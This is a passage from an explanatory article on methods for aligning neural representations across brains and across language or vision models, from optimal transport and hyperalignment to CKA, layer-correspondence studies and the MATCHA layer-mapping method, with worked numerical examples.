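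In return, the result is easier to interpret, because each voxel in B receives a weighted average of voxels in A. The two brains can also have different numbers of voxels. If A has two and B has three, each voxel in A sends out half of the total weight and each voxel in B receives a third. One solution fills B's first voxel from A's first, B's third from A's second, and B's second with a sixth from each. This is a soft matching, in which one unit can correspond to parts of several. Researchers usually add a term that rewards spreading the weight more evenly, which makes the problem faster to solve and the matching softer.

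Plain optimal transport is as indifferent to anatomy as Procrustes alignment. Thual and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning individual brains with Fused Unbalanced Gromov-Wasserstein*, add two things to it. Leaving aside the term for even spreading, they minimise

$$(1-\alpha)\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}P_{ij} \;+\; \alpha\sum_{i,j,k,l}\left(D^A_{ik} - D^B_{jl}\right)^2 P_{ij}P_{kl} \;+\; \rho\,L(P)$$

The first sum is the functional cost from before. In the second, $D^A_{ik}$ is the distance between points $i$ and $k$ along the cortical surface of brain A, and $D^B_{jl}$ is the distance between $j$ and $l$ in brain B. If $i$ is matched to $j$ and $k$ to $l$, the term is large when $i$ and $k$ are neighbours but $j$ and $l$ are far apart, so neighbours tend to stay neighbours. The second sum is the Gromov-Wasserstein part. It only compares distances within one brain to distances within the other, so the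 two brains need no common coordinates. "Fused" refers to combining the two sums, with $\alpha$ setting the balance.

The last term makes the method unbalanced. Points no longer have to send and receive their full share, but $L(P)$ penalizes departures from this rule. A small face area can then spread over a larger one, and tissue without a good counterpart can go partly or wholly unmatched. A large $\rho$ restores the strict rule. The methods described earlier lack this option and find a place for every voxel or time course, whether or not a real match exists. Thual and colleagues found that their alignment increased the correlation between people's activity on independent data. However, their method requires choosing more settings.

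### How the methods compare

An alignment method can raise the correlation between people simply by smoothing their data, which makes methods hard to compare. *Integrating anatomical and functional landmarks for interparticipant alignment of imaging data* therefore recommends comparing them by decoding accuracy across people, which smoothing is less likely to inflate. In its test, researchers fit the alignment on brain responses to films, then train a classifier on some people's brain maps for 18 tasks, such as moving the left hand or viewing faces, and check whether it can identify the task from other people's maps.

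*An empirical evaluation of functional alignment using inter-subject decoding* (Bazeille and colleagues, 2021), the best-known benchmark of this kind, compared five methods on four public datasets. Functional alignment generally improved decoding over anatomical alignment, though the best method depended on the setting. According to Andreella and colleagues' summary of the results for single regions, SRM and optimal transport did better than hyperalignment, with or without searchlights. Optimal transport did well even though it can't subtract voxels, which suggests that subtraction matters less in real brains than in the two-voxel example, because a real voxel can usually be matched to many similar ones.

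Papathanasiou, Achterberg and colleagues (2026) tested SRM and Procrustes alignment in *Task-guided cross-subject latent alignment*, using the Natural Scenes Dataset, whose participants each saw about 10,000 photographs. They fitted both methods, with 32 shared dimensions, on 872 pictures that all participants had seen, and tested them on 128 others that four of the participants had in common. The task was to use one person's response to a picture to identify another person's response to the same picture. SRM succeeded in 21.8% of cases and Procrustes alignment in 18.4%, compared with 0.8% by chance. Both methods aligned responses to the 872 training pictures clearly better than responses to the 128 new ones, so the problem of narrow stimulus sets persists even with several hundred varied photographs.

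They also showed that a method can seem to preserve more of the brain's signal than it does. When they compressed responses into the shared space and then reconstructed them, the reconstructions from SRM and Procrustes alignment correlated with the original responses at 0.71 and 0.75. Their correlations with responses from a different viewing of the same picture were below 0.2, because the reconstructions included noise specific to the original viewing. Both methods also exceeded the estimated limit on how much of the response the stimulus could explain, reaching 138% and 155% of it, which is only possible if they reproduce noise.

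Papathanasiou and colleagues' method, which uses an image-recognition network as a guide and needs no shared pictures, retrieved the right response in 46.2% of cases. The comparison favored their method, because it learned from all the pictures that only one person had seen, about ten times as many as the other two methods could use. The gap narrowed with more dimensions. In another test, they predicted one person's brain responses from another's, passed the predictions to an image decoder and scored retrieval in two directions. With 512 dimensions, their method scored higher in one direction (86.5%, against 83.1% for SRM and 81.3% for Procrustes alignment) and lower in the other (76.3%, against 81.1% and 80.3%).

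## Aligning brains without shared stimuli, and choosing the right kind of map

Procrustes alignment and SRM pair up the rows of different people's data, and the rows only correspond if everyone saw the same thing at the same moment. This excludes people lying at rest in the scanner, animals moving at their own pace, and most attempts to combine data from different laboratories, which rarely show the same pictures. To align such data, researchers need either something else to put in the rows or a method that doesn't need matching rows.

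### Matching places by their connections

*A computational model of shared fine-scale structure in the human connectome* (Guntupalli, Feilong and Haxby, 2018) aligns brains by their functional connections. Two places in the brain are functionally connected if their activity rises and falls together, which researchers measure as the correlation between their time courses. In connectivity hyperalignment, the columns of a person's matrix are still locations in a patch of cortex, but each row is a target region elsewhere in the brain, and each entry is the correlation between location and target. Locations in two different brains should correspond if they have the same pattern of connections, even if the brains were active at different moments.

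1. They spread 1,284 target regions evenly over the cortex, each with a radius of 13 mm, in the same anatomical places in everyone.
2. They summarised each region by three time courses, because a single average would hide the variety of responses inside it. To make sure that the first time course in one person corresponded to the first in another, they ran a rough hyperalignment inside each region and took the three strongest components of the group average. This gave 3,852 targets.
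3. In each searchlight, with a radius of 20 mm, they correlated every location with all the targets, then aligned the resulting matrices as in ordinary searchlight hyperalignment.

They applied this to 11 people who had watched *Raiders of the Lost Ark* and to 20 people from the Human Connectome Project, a public collection of brain scans, who had rested in the scanner for about 15 minutes. They fitted the rotations on half of the film or on one resting session, and tested them on the other half or another session. The test compared each location's connections to the whole cortex with the average for the same location in other people. For the film data, the correlation rose from 0.15 with anatomical alignment to 0.67 with connectivity hyperalignment. For the resting data, it rose from 0.35 to 0.66, even though the baseline there was a more advanced method that uses several kinds of brain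 scan.

Part of the gain could come from noise reduction, since the fitted matrices give noisy locations little weight. Guntupalli and colleagues checked this by applying the same filtering but leaving each person's data in its anatomical position. The correlations were then only 0.22 and 0.41, so most of the improvement comes from alignment.

Aligning connections also aligned what the locations respond to. With rotations fitted on connections, a classifier identified 15-second film segments from other people's responses with 10.4% accuracy, compared with 1.0% for anatomical alignment and under 0.1% by chance. Hyperalignment fitted on the responses themselves reached 13.7% but matched connections less well (0.575 against 0.67). Rotations fitted on resting data also raised the similarity between people's activation maps for simple tasks, though only from 0.58 to 0.65.

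Connectivity hyperalignment works without shared stimuli but requires shared anatomy, because the target regions must already be in roughly the same places in each brain. Two transformers have no common anatomy, so applying the method to them would first require finding reference components in both models by other means.

### Matching activity during the same movement

Electrodes in an animal's brain typically record about a hundred neurons, which differ between animals and change over weeks even in the same animal. Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2020) developed a way to compare recordings despite these changes in *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior*. Their monkeys moved a handle from the centre of a workspace to one of eight targets, so the researchers could pair trials by target and by time since the movement began.

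For each session, they first used principal component analysis to reduce the activity of all the neurons to a few time courses, ten in the case of primary motor cortex. They call these the latent dynamics. They then applied canonical correlation analysis to two sessions, A and B. If $L_A$ and $L_B$ hold the latent dynamics, with one row per time point, the method looks for the weights $a$ and $b$ that solve

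$$\max_{a,\,b}\ \mathrm{corr}(L_A a,\ L_B b)$$

Canonical correlation analysis then finds a second pair of weighted combinations that correlate as strongly as possible but are uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. One can compute all the pairs at once by replacing each centred matrix with an orthonormal basis for its columns, $Q_A$ and $Q_B$, and taking the singular value decomposition of $Q_A^\top Q_B$. The singular values are the canonical correlations, which measure how similar the two sessions are. The solution to the Procrustes problem does not use the singular values.

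Gallego and colleagues compared sessions within each monkey, up to two years apart. In one monkey's primary motor cortex, after alignment, correlations between days were 93% as high as those between blocks of trials on a single day. Without alignment, they were 38% as high. The correlations fell when they distorted the latent dynamics with a nonlinear function, so the method doesn't align just any two recordings of the same task.

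In *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour*, Safaie, Chang and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to different animals. They compared 126 pairs of sessions from different monkeys, drawn from 21 sessions with three monkeys. The correlations were nearly as high as those between two sets of trials from one monkey in one session, and far above those for randomly chosen stretches of activity. They also trained a network to predict the path of one monkey's hand from its aligned latent dynamics and tested it on another monkey. It did almost as well as networks trained and tested on the same monkey. Correlations among four mice that reached for and pulled a joystick were lower, probably because the mice moved less consistently.

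Canonical correlation analysis picks out the best-matching combinations of signals, so it might find high correlations between any smooth signals recorded during a few stereotyped movements. However, Safaie and colleagues got broadly similar results with Procrustes alignment, and neural activity from different monkeys doing the same task matched much better than activity from one monkey doing two related tasks.

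The method still needs shared behaviour. In a freer task, where monkeys reached for randomly placed targets, Safaie and colleagues had to sort the reaches by starting point and direction and pair the similar ones, which gave up to 29 kinds of reach. It isn't obvious how to do this for behaviour that doesn't divide into comparable movements.

They also asked whether similar behaviour guarantees similar dynamics, and for this they used artificial networks. They trained recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves, to produce the monkeys' reaches. Some of the networks had an extra term in their training objective:

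$$L_{\text{constrained}} = L + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_i^2$$

Here $L$ is the error in the reaches, and $c_i$ is the $i$th canonical correlation with a network trained earlier. As $\alpha$ increased, the dynamics became less alike while the reaches stayed nearly the same. So two networks can behave alike but differ internally, at least when one is trained to differ from the other.

### Matching distances alone

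Every method so far takes some correspondence as given, whether of stimuli, regions or movements, but Masafumi Oizumi's group at the University of Tokyo uses none. They reason that a picture's place among all the other pictures may be enough to identify it. If one brain's responses to an apple are close to its responses to a peach and far from those to a chair, a picture with the same distances to the other pictures in another brain may also be the apple. Takeda, Abe and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised alignment reveals structural commonalities and differences in neural representations*, look for the matching of pictures that makes the distances within one brain agree best with those within the other. They minimise the Gromov-Wasserstein term that Thual and colleagues used to keep neighbouring tissue together, but here the points are pictures instead of places on the cortex, and the distance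 between two pictures is how much a brain's responses to them differ. The researchers know which picture is which, but they use this only to score the result.

The invented responses to a face, a house and a shoe from the Procrustes example show how the method can go wrong.

| Pair of pictures | Distance in A | Distance in B |
|---|---|---|
| Face and house | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Face and shoe | 11.2 | 12.8 |
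| House and shoe | 11.2 | 8.2 |

The correct matching leaves a total squared difference of 21.0 over the three pairs. Matching A's shoe to B's face leaves only 5.0, because the closest pair in A then corresponds to the closest pair in B. The other two pictures can be matched either way, since A's face and house are equally far from its shoe. Three pictures are too few to prevent such errors. With 118 pictures, a wrong matching would have to fit all 6,903 distances by chance.

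The optimisation has many local minima, so Takeda and colleagues ran it 100 times, varying the strength of a term that controls how widely the matching spreads, and kept the solution with the smallest mismatch. On recordings from mice that saw 118 natural scenes, the method matched between 47.4% and 100% of the scenes correctly, depending on the area of visual cortex, compared with 0.85% by chance. On fMRI data from people who saw 515 scenes, it matched 21% correctly in primary visual cortex and 11% in two higher areas, compared with 0.2% by chance. When it made errors in the higher areas, it often matched a scene to another in the same category, such as a chair to a dining table.

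Takeda and colleagues got these results by splitting the animals or people into two groups, averaging the distances within each group (16 mice or four people), and matching the averages. Matching one individual to another gave statistically unreliable results, so the study doesn't establish that the method can align two individual brains. Artificial networks have much less noise, which might remove this obstacle.

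Unsupervised matching is also a stricter test than correlation. In one part of the mouse thalamus, the two groups' distances correlated at about 0.4, but the method matched only 2.8% of the scenes. Between two different areas of visual cortex, the correlation was 0.53 and the matching rate 2.2%. Two tables of distances can therefore be moderately correlated even when they don't identify the scenes.

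The output is a matching of stimuli, which doesn't yet give a map between neurons or voxels. *Unsupervised method for representation transfer from one brain to another* uses such a matching to build the transformation between two brains. Papathanasiou and colleagues' method also does without shared pictures, but it goes through a third system, an image-recognition network. Each person has a separate encoder into a common space, and a single decoder, shared by everyone, must reconstruct the network's activations from that space. The decoder can only do this if similar pictures end up at similar points for everyone.

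### How much freedom a map should have

The methods also differ in the kind of map they allow. A one-to-one matching only reorders the neurons. Rotations include every reordering, linear maps include every rotation, and nonlinear maps include every linear one. A good fit is weaker evidence of similarity when the method allows a wider class of maps.

In the Procrustes example, the best rotation left a total squared mismatch of 12. A free linear map reduces it to zero:

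$$X_A \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & 0.8 \\ -0.8 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix} = X_B$$

This perfect fit is not evidence that the two systems are alike. The map has four adjustable numbers, and because each voxel's responses average zero, B's data contain only four independent numbers. A linear map with different entries would have fitted any other responses in B just as well. Real experiments use many more stimuli and test the map on new ones, but a linear map can still stretch a faint signal in one system until it matches a dominant signal in the other. A rotation can't, because it preserves the size of every signal.

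A rotation can still hide differences between individual neurons. Suppose each neuron in one network responds to a single kind of edge, while each neuron in another responds to a mixture of all of them. If the second network is a rotated copy of the first, Procrustes alignment treats the two as identical. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, propose a measure that ignores the order of the neurons but still depends on what each one responds to. The soft-matching distance is the square root of the minimum value of the basic optimal transport objective, with neurons in place of voxels. If the networks have equally many neurons, the optimal plan is a one-to-one matching, apart from rare ties. The distance is the same in both directions and satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance between two networks is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third.

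Matching each neuron to its best partner separately and averaging the correlations is simpler, but Khosla and Williams show that it can mislead. If two networks of three neurons each have nothing in common, and a third network consists of copies of all six neurons, each small network gets a perfect score of 1 against the large one, even though the small networks score 0 against each other. With soft matching, each small network scores 0.5 against the large one, because half of the large network's neurons have no real counterpart in it. Without this correction, a very wide layer would score as similar to almost any other layer.

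Soft matching can test whether networks have privileged axes, meaning that information tends to line up with individual neurons in a way that recurs across networks. If only the overall geometry mattered, separately trained networks would match neuron by neuron no better than they would after a random rotation of one of them. Khosla and Williams found that the responses of single units recur more than chance would predict, even in deep layers of artificial networks and in biological ones. This fits with the extreme coordinates that Elhage and colleagues found in the residual stream, although their finding did not establish that particular axes recur across models. A match can be better than chance and still be poor, so someone who wants to transfer a finding about a particular neuron needs to know how good that neuron's best match is.

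### Using the differences between animals as a standard

In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) propose a way to choose the class of maps by experiment when judging whether an artificial network is a good model of a brain area. Requiring a one-to-one matching is too strict, because even two people's brains don't match in this way. Estimates of the number of neurons in the neocortex differ by up to a factor of two. But a very flexible map may match the brain to a network that works quite differently. They suggest finding the strictest class of maps that relates one animal to another as accurately as possible, which they call the inter-animal transform class, and then using that class to compare the network with the animals.

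The comparison has to run in both directions. Researchers usually only predict brain responses from the network, but a network with many irrelevant features could pass that test. If the network resembles a typical animal, an animal's responses should predict the network's features too.

To test this on a population they could measure completely, they trained copies of an AlexNet image model that differed only in their random seeds and compared them on 10,000 images. In the middle layers, linear maps between copies were only moderately accurate because of the activation function, the nonlinear step that turns a unit's total input into its output. The units' total inputs were close to linearly related across copies, their outputs less so, and the total inputs in the next layer were close to linearly related again. They call this the zippering effect.

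An invented example shows how it arises. The copies used the softplus function, $\ln(1+e^x)$. Suppose a unit in one copy receives inputs of 2, 0 and −2 for three images, and a unit in the other receives −2, 0 and 2. The inputs differ only in sign, but the outputs are 2.13, 0.69 and 0.13 in the first copy and 0.13, 0.69 and 2.13 in the second, and no straight line passes through the three pairs. Thobani and colleagues therefore undo the softplus, apply a linear map and reapply the softplus. This predicted responses in the other copy much better than a linear map did, and almost as well as a seven-layer network trained on a million response patterns.

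They also wanted the map to keep different layers apart. For each set of responses, they computed

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where $a$ is the average dissimilarity to the same layer in other copies and $b$ is the average dissimilarity to all other layers. Invented numbers show how a map can fail by being too strict or too flexible.

| Map | $a$ | $b$ | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too strict | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
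| Well chosen | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Too flexible | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

In the simulated population, soft matching was too strict. It gave rather low similarity scores even to the same layer in two copies, and it scored layers 2 and 3 as less alike than layers 2 and 4. The seven-layer network was too flexible, which made the layers hard to tell apart. The map that accounted for the softplus had the highest score of the predictive maps. Thobani and colleagues also report that in mouse recordings and human fMRI, the maps chosen in this way predicted responses accurately and still separated brain areas.

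The comparison covered a handful of known classes, so a stricter class that predicts equally well may exist. The scoring also requires knowing in advance which responses come from the same area or layer. This is easy for two copies of one architecture, but for two models of different depths, which layers correspond is part of what researchers want to find out. If the zippering effect also occurs in transformers, a poor linear fit between the MLP neurons of two models may partly reflect the activation function, so researchers should try mapping the neurons' inputs before concluding that the models differ.

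### Prediction without intervention

These studies fitted maps to recordings and checked whether the maps predicted other recordings, or whether a decoder still worked after the transfer. None of them used a map from one brain to change the activity in another. To test a map causally, an experimenter would find a pattern of activity that makes one monkey reach to the left, use the map to compute the corresponding pattern in a second monkey, produce that pattern by stimulation, and see whether the second monkey also reaches to the left.

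Safaie and colleagues' work on motor cortex shows why prediction can't replace such a test. Motor cortex helps control the arm and also receives signals from it as it moves. Two monkeys that make the same reach get similar feedback, so some of the similarity between their brain activity may be an effect of the movement. Safaie and colleagues therefore also analysed the period before the movement, when the monkeys knew the target but had not yet moved. The latent dynamics matched about as well as during the reach, and a classifier trained on one monkey identified the other's upcoming target almost as accurately as one trained on the same monkey. This rules out feedback from the reach itself, but it doesn't show that the shared dynamics cause the movement, since a signal can predict a movement without causing it.

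Safaie and colleagues suggest that aligned decoders could shorten the training people need to control a prosthesis. But a decoder only reads activity. Writing a precise pattern into a large population of neurons is much harder, and fMRI can't do it at all. In an artificial network, an experimenter can set every activation to any value. Safaie and colleagues could have done this with their recurrent networks, but they compared the networks' activity and weights without transferring activity from one to another.

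## Which layers of two networks correspond

Networks with different architectures have no common structure to guide a comparison, and the closest substitute is the order of their layers. If researchers knew that layer 8 of a 16-layer model corresponds to layers 13 to 15 of a 28-layer model, they would know roughly where in the second model to look for a circuit found in the first.

### Brain-alignment methods applied to networks

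Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks*, fitted the shared response model (SRM) to trained networks, treating each network like a person in a brain scanner. They trained 40 image classifiers, ten for each combination of network design (a small convolutional network or the 18-layer ResNet18) and labelled image set (CIFAR10, with 10 classes, or CIFAR100, with 100).

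They also proved when SRM can align two networks perfectly. Let $A$ and $B$ hold the two networks' responses, with one column per image, so that $A^\top A$ is a table of how similar each pair of images is within the first network. The tables of the two networks are equal exactly when both networks contain the same shared responses $S$ in different orientations:

$$A = W_A S, \qquad B = W_B S, \qquad W_A^\top W_A = W_B^\top W_B = I$$

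If such an $S$ exists, the orientations cancel, so $A^\top A = S^\top W_A^\top W_A S = S^\top S = B^\top B$. Conversely, if the tables are equal, the singular value decompositions $A = U_A\Sigma V^\top$ and $B = U_B\Sigma V^\top$ have the same $\Sigma$ and $V$ (barring ties), so $S = \Sigma V^\top$ works for both networks.

Real networks came close to this in some layers. In the last hidden layer of the small networks, the shared responses explained 91% of the variance on CIFAR10 and 89% on CIFAR100. They explained less in earlier layers and in ResNet18. Lu and colleagues attribute the agreement to the common images and the common task. The output layer can compensate for any rotation of its input, so training does not favor one orientation over another. However, Lu and colleagues compared only networks of the same design, and only layers in the same position.

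Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, aligned four large vision transformers trained in different ways. They used generalized Procrustes analysis, which rotates the models' responses onto a common template, as hyperalignment does with brain responses. Three models had a width of 1,280 and the fourth had a width of 1,536. The researchers made the widths equal by adding columns of zeros to the narrower models' data, which leaves the distances between images unchanged.

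They then measured how far each of 1,024 Wikipedia images lay from its place in the template, averaged over the four models. On images where the vision models agreed with each other, they also agreed more with language models given the captions, up to twice as much in some pairings. Disagreement among three of the vision models predicted how far the fourth would deviate on each image, though only moderately (correlations of 0.21 to 0.43). How well two networks match therefore depends partly on which inputs the experimenter chooses. This study doesn't show which layers correspond either, because it used only the second-to-last block of each model.

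### Scoring every pair of layers

To find corresponding layers, researchers usually compute a similarity score for every pair of layers and arrange the scores in a table with one row for each layer of one model and one column for each layer of the other. A common choice is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019. In its simplest version, $X$ and $Y$ hold the responses of two layers to the same inputs, with one row per input, and each column has an average of zero:

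$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

CKA is 0 if no unit in one layer correlates with any unit in the other, and 1 if one layer is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other. For the two people in the Procrustes example, the numerator is 5,800 and the denominator is 7,000, so CKA is 0.83.

CKA works for layers of different widths because it in effect compares their tables of similarities between inputs. But it gives only a score, not a map that could transfer a classifier or a steering vector from one model to another. Directions with the largest responses also count far more than the others, because the formula squares the responses. This could matter in transformers, where a few coordinates of the residual stream can hold extreme values.

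### The relative-depth rule

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, used a score that depends only on which inputs are close together. They gave 2,048 web texts to 24 language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and recorded the activations at the last token of each text after every layer. (Model families split texts into different tokens, so it's easier to compare one vector per text than one per token.) For each text, they listed the ten other texts with the most similar activations, and then measured how far the lists from two layers agreed:

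$$s(f,g) = \frac{1}{k\,n}\sum_{x}\left|\,U_f(x)\cap U_g(x)\,\right|$$

Here $U_f(x)$ is the set of the $k = 10$ nearest neighbours of text $x$ according to layer $f$, and $n$ is the number of texts.

One text introduced a series on training for ice climbing. Its ten nearest neighbours at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and its ten at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B had seven texts in common, while two random lists would share 0.05 on average. The neighbours had little to do with climbing, but many ended with an invitation to follow somebody on Twitter. The lists from layer 30 of the Llama model and layer 40 of the Gemma model shared six texts, and the Llama list had none in common with the same model's list from layer 10. So the lists change from layer to layer within a model, and they change in similar ways in two models from different companies.

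For every pair of models, the table of similarity scores had a diagonal of high values, meaning that a layer tends to be most similar to the layer the same fraction of the way through the other model. Middle layers matched as well as early and late ones.

The relative-depth rule is only approximate. It would match layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, with layer 13 of Gemma-2-9B, which has 42, yet Gemma's layer 20 shared seven out of ten neighbours with Llama's layer 10. The deviation is larger between Llama-3.1-70B (80 layers) and Mistral-7B (32 layers). Wolfram and Schein found that the early layers of these two models correspond almost one to one, while many middle layers of the larger model correspond to few in the smaller one. If layer 15 of the larger model matches layer 15 of the smaller one, the rule is off by nine layers, because it predicts layer 6. They suggest that every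 model needs a similar number of layers to parse its input, and that small models can do the more abstract work in the middle with fewer layers.

They tested the diagonal for significance by comparing it with tables in which they had shuffled blocks of neighbouring cells, and every pair of models passed ($p < 0.005$). The test is less demanding for models of very unequal depth, because it counts a cell as on the diagonal if it lies in a band that widens with the difference in depth. For 80 layers against 32, the band covers 61% of the table.

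The pattern also depends on the texts the models read. Gemma-2-9B and its instruction-tuned version matched at all depths on web texts, but their late layers were much less similar on prompts that test how well a model follows instructions. When one model read book passages in English and the other read German translations, only a weak diagonal remained.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, reached a similar result with linear maps. They trained a separate map from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B, which have the same tokenizer, and measured the relative error

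$$\frac{\|h - \hat h\|}{\|h\|}$$

where $h$ is the larger model's activation and $\hat h$ the prediction from the smaller one. Layers at the same relative depth predicted each other best. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model probably spreads the same kind of computation over more layers and doesn't use the extra ones for something new.

The experiment only weakly supports this conclusion. The error depends mostly on the directions in which the activations are largest, so the larger model could compute something new in a few directions where they are small without raising the error much. The experiment also tested only one pair of models, both from the same family.

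### Matching all the layers at once

If each layer is matched to its highest-scoring partner, several layers of one model can share a partner while other layers have none, and the matches can change when the two models swap roles. Shah and Khosla (2025), in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, choose all the matches together by solving optimal transport problems at two levels.

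The inner level compares layer $\ell$ of model A with layer $m$ of model B by soft matching of their neurons:

$$C_{\ell m} = \min_{Q}\ \sum_{i,j} Q_{ij}\,\bigl(1 - \mathrm{corr}(x_i, y_j)\bigr)$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_j$ are the responses of neuron $i$ in the first layer and neuron $j$ in the second, and $Q$ must use every neuron in a layer equally. The outer level takes the resulting costs and matches the layers:

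$$\min_{P \ge 0}\ \sum_{\ell,m} P_{\ell m}\,C_{\ell m} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_m P_{\ell m} = \frac{1}{L}, \quad \sum_\ell P_{\ell m} = \frac{1}{M}$$

$L$ and $M$ are the numbers of layers in A and B. The table $P$ is a layer map.

Suppose A has two layers and B has four, and the inner level has produced these (invented) costs:

| | B's layer 1 | B's layer 2 | B's layer 3 | B's layer 4 |
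|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's layer 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| A's layer 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

1. Each of A's layers has a weight of 1/2 to send, and each of B's layers must receive 1/4. Each of A's layers therefore has enough for two of B's.
2. Three of B's layers are closer to A's layer 1. The preference is strongest for B's layer 1 (by 0.5), then layer 2 (by 0.3), then layer 3 (by 0.2).
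3. The cheapest solution gives up the weakest preference. A's layer 1 sends its weight to B's layers 1 and 2, and A's layer 2 sends its weight to B's layers 3 and 4. The total cost is (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.4)/4 = 0.35.

Pairing each of A's layers with its best match in B would have matched layer 1 to B's layer 1 and layer 2 to B's layer 4, leaving out B's two middle layers.

To test a layer map, Shah and Khosla use it to predict A's neurons from B's on new inputs. In the example, the prediction for A's layer 1 is the average of the predictions from B's layers 1 and 2. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses, averaged over neurons and layers. For language models, they used 2,552 sentences and held out 20% of them. They averaged the activations over all tokens in each sentence. As a control, they shuffled the rows of $P$, which gave each layer of A the partners of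 some other layer, but kept the neuron matching for each pair of layers.

| Models | Multi-level transport | Shuffled layers | Best single layer | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B and 3B | 0.558 | 0.510 | 0.505 | 0.737 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B and 3B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.477 | 0.848 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B and Llama-3.2 1B | 0.522 | 0.500 | 0.511 | 0.848 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B and Llama-3.2 3B | 0.531 | 0.513 | 0.524 | 0.694 |
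| Llama-3.2 1B and Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.432 | 0.411 | 0.380 | 0.841 |
| Llama-3.2 3B and Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.383 | 0.374 | 0.346 | 0.784 |

Multi-level transport beat the shuffled control for every pair, but only slightly. Matching the right layers added 0.048 for the two Llama models and only 0.009 for Llama 3B and Qwen 3B. In four of the six pairs, the shuffled control also beat the best single layer. This suggests that much of the advantage over single layers comes from averaging several layers, regardless of which ones. Shah and Khosla expected the control to do fairly well, because it still finds the best match for each neuron. Layers of one transformer also resemble each other, since the residual stream carries most of its content forward.

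The linear predictions, which used one layer at a time, did far better than any of the neuron matchings, probably because the residual stream can be rotated freely, which makes its individual coordinates poor units to match. Shah and Khosla confirmed that rotations matter in vision transformers. When they added a rotation to the inner level, the scores for ten pairs of models rose from a range of 0.149–0.588 to 0.580–0.850. They couldn't add the rotation for language models because it required too much computation.

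### The rule that every layer must have a match

The constraints on $P$ make a layer map look more orderly than the distances between layers. In the example, B's layer 3 is matched to A's layer 2, although B's layer 3 is closer to A's layer 1. It would still receive a match even if it did something that A never does. One way to relax the requirement that every layer be matched would be to use Thual and colleagues' unbalanced transport, which lets brain tissue go partly unmatched.

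The constraints don't determine the order of the matches, though, because a map that connected early layers to late ones could satisfy them just as well. Shah and Khosla scored how close each map came to the diagonal, where 1 means that every layer matches the layer at the same relative depth. Their maps for language models scored between 0.83 and 0.96. A map that spread every layer evenly over the other model would score about 0.65, and when each layer was matched to its best partner, four of the six pairs scored between 0.59 and 0.67. So the costs contain information about depth, even if using it hardly improves the predictions.

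The method worked better on brains than on language models. Shah and Khosla used data from four people in the Natural Scenes Dataset who had all seen the same 1,000 pictures, and treated seven regions of visual cortex as layers and voxels as neurons. With seven regions on each side, the optimal map is one-to-one, which leaves 5,040 possible maps. In all six pairs of people, the method matched every region to the same region in the other person without any information about anatomy. Shuffling the regions nearly halved the scores, for example from 0.244 to 0.135, so the pairing of regions mattered much more here than the pairing of layers did in language models.

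Matching each region to its best partner separately gave slightly better predictions in most pairs, and the resulting maps were nearly right. In four of the six pairs, the maps' scores for closeness to the diagonal correspond to one region shifted by a single place in the list. The one-to-one rule probably corrected these errors. The rule helps when each region has one counterpart, which is a safe assumption for the visual cortex of two people but not for two language models.

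Shah and Khosla also added a third level that matches training checkpoints. For two 14-million-parameter Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, it matched 154 checkpoints of one run to 154 of the other in roughly the right order. Researchers can use it to compare development, one of Trott's five axes, without first choosing a particular kind of head to track.

### A layer map learned from prompts

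*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) introduces MATCHA, a method that trains a small network to predict one model's activations from another's, rather than solving a transport problem. Let $Y$ hold model B's activations at the last token of a prompt, with one row per layer. MATCHA predicts model A's corresponding activations from $Y$ in two stages.

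The first stage is the layer map. Each layer of A has a learned query vector, and the queries form the rows of a matrix $Q$. Each layer of B gets a key, which is its activation multiplied by a learned matrix $W_K$. As in an attention head, the match between queries and keys determines the weights:

$$\alpha = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,(YW_K)^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of a query. Row $\ell$ of $\alpha$ contains the share that each layer of B contributes to layer $\ell$ of A. For the two-layer and four-layer models, the rows might be (0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6). Each row adds up to 1, but the columns can add up to anything, so a layer of B that doesn't help can go unused. The keys depend on the prompt, so the layer map does too.

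The second stage is the feature map, which converts the mixed activations from B's space into A's:

$$Z = \alpha Y W, \qquad \hat X = Z + \mathrm{FF}(Z)$$

$W$ is a learned matrix that allows the two models to have different widths, and $\mathrm{FF}$ is a small two-layer network. All layers share the same feature map.

Sudakov and colleagues trained MATCHA on all 42 ordered pairs of seven models (three Llama, three Qwen and one Gemma), which have 16 to 36 layers each. They used about 1,000 prompts for training and validation and 300 for testing. They measured recall, the share of test prompts for which the predicted activations were closer to A's real activations on that prompt than to its activations on any other test prompt. Random guessing would give a recall of about 0.003.

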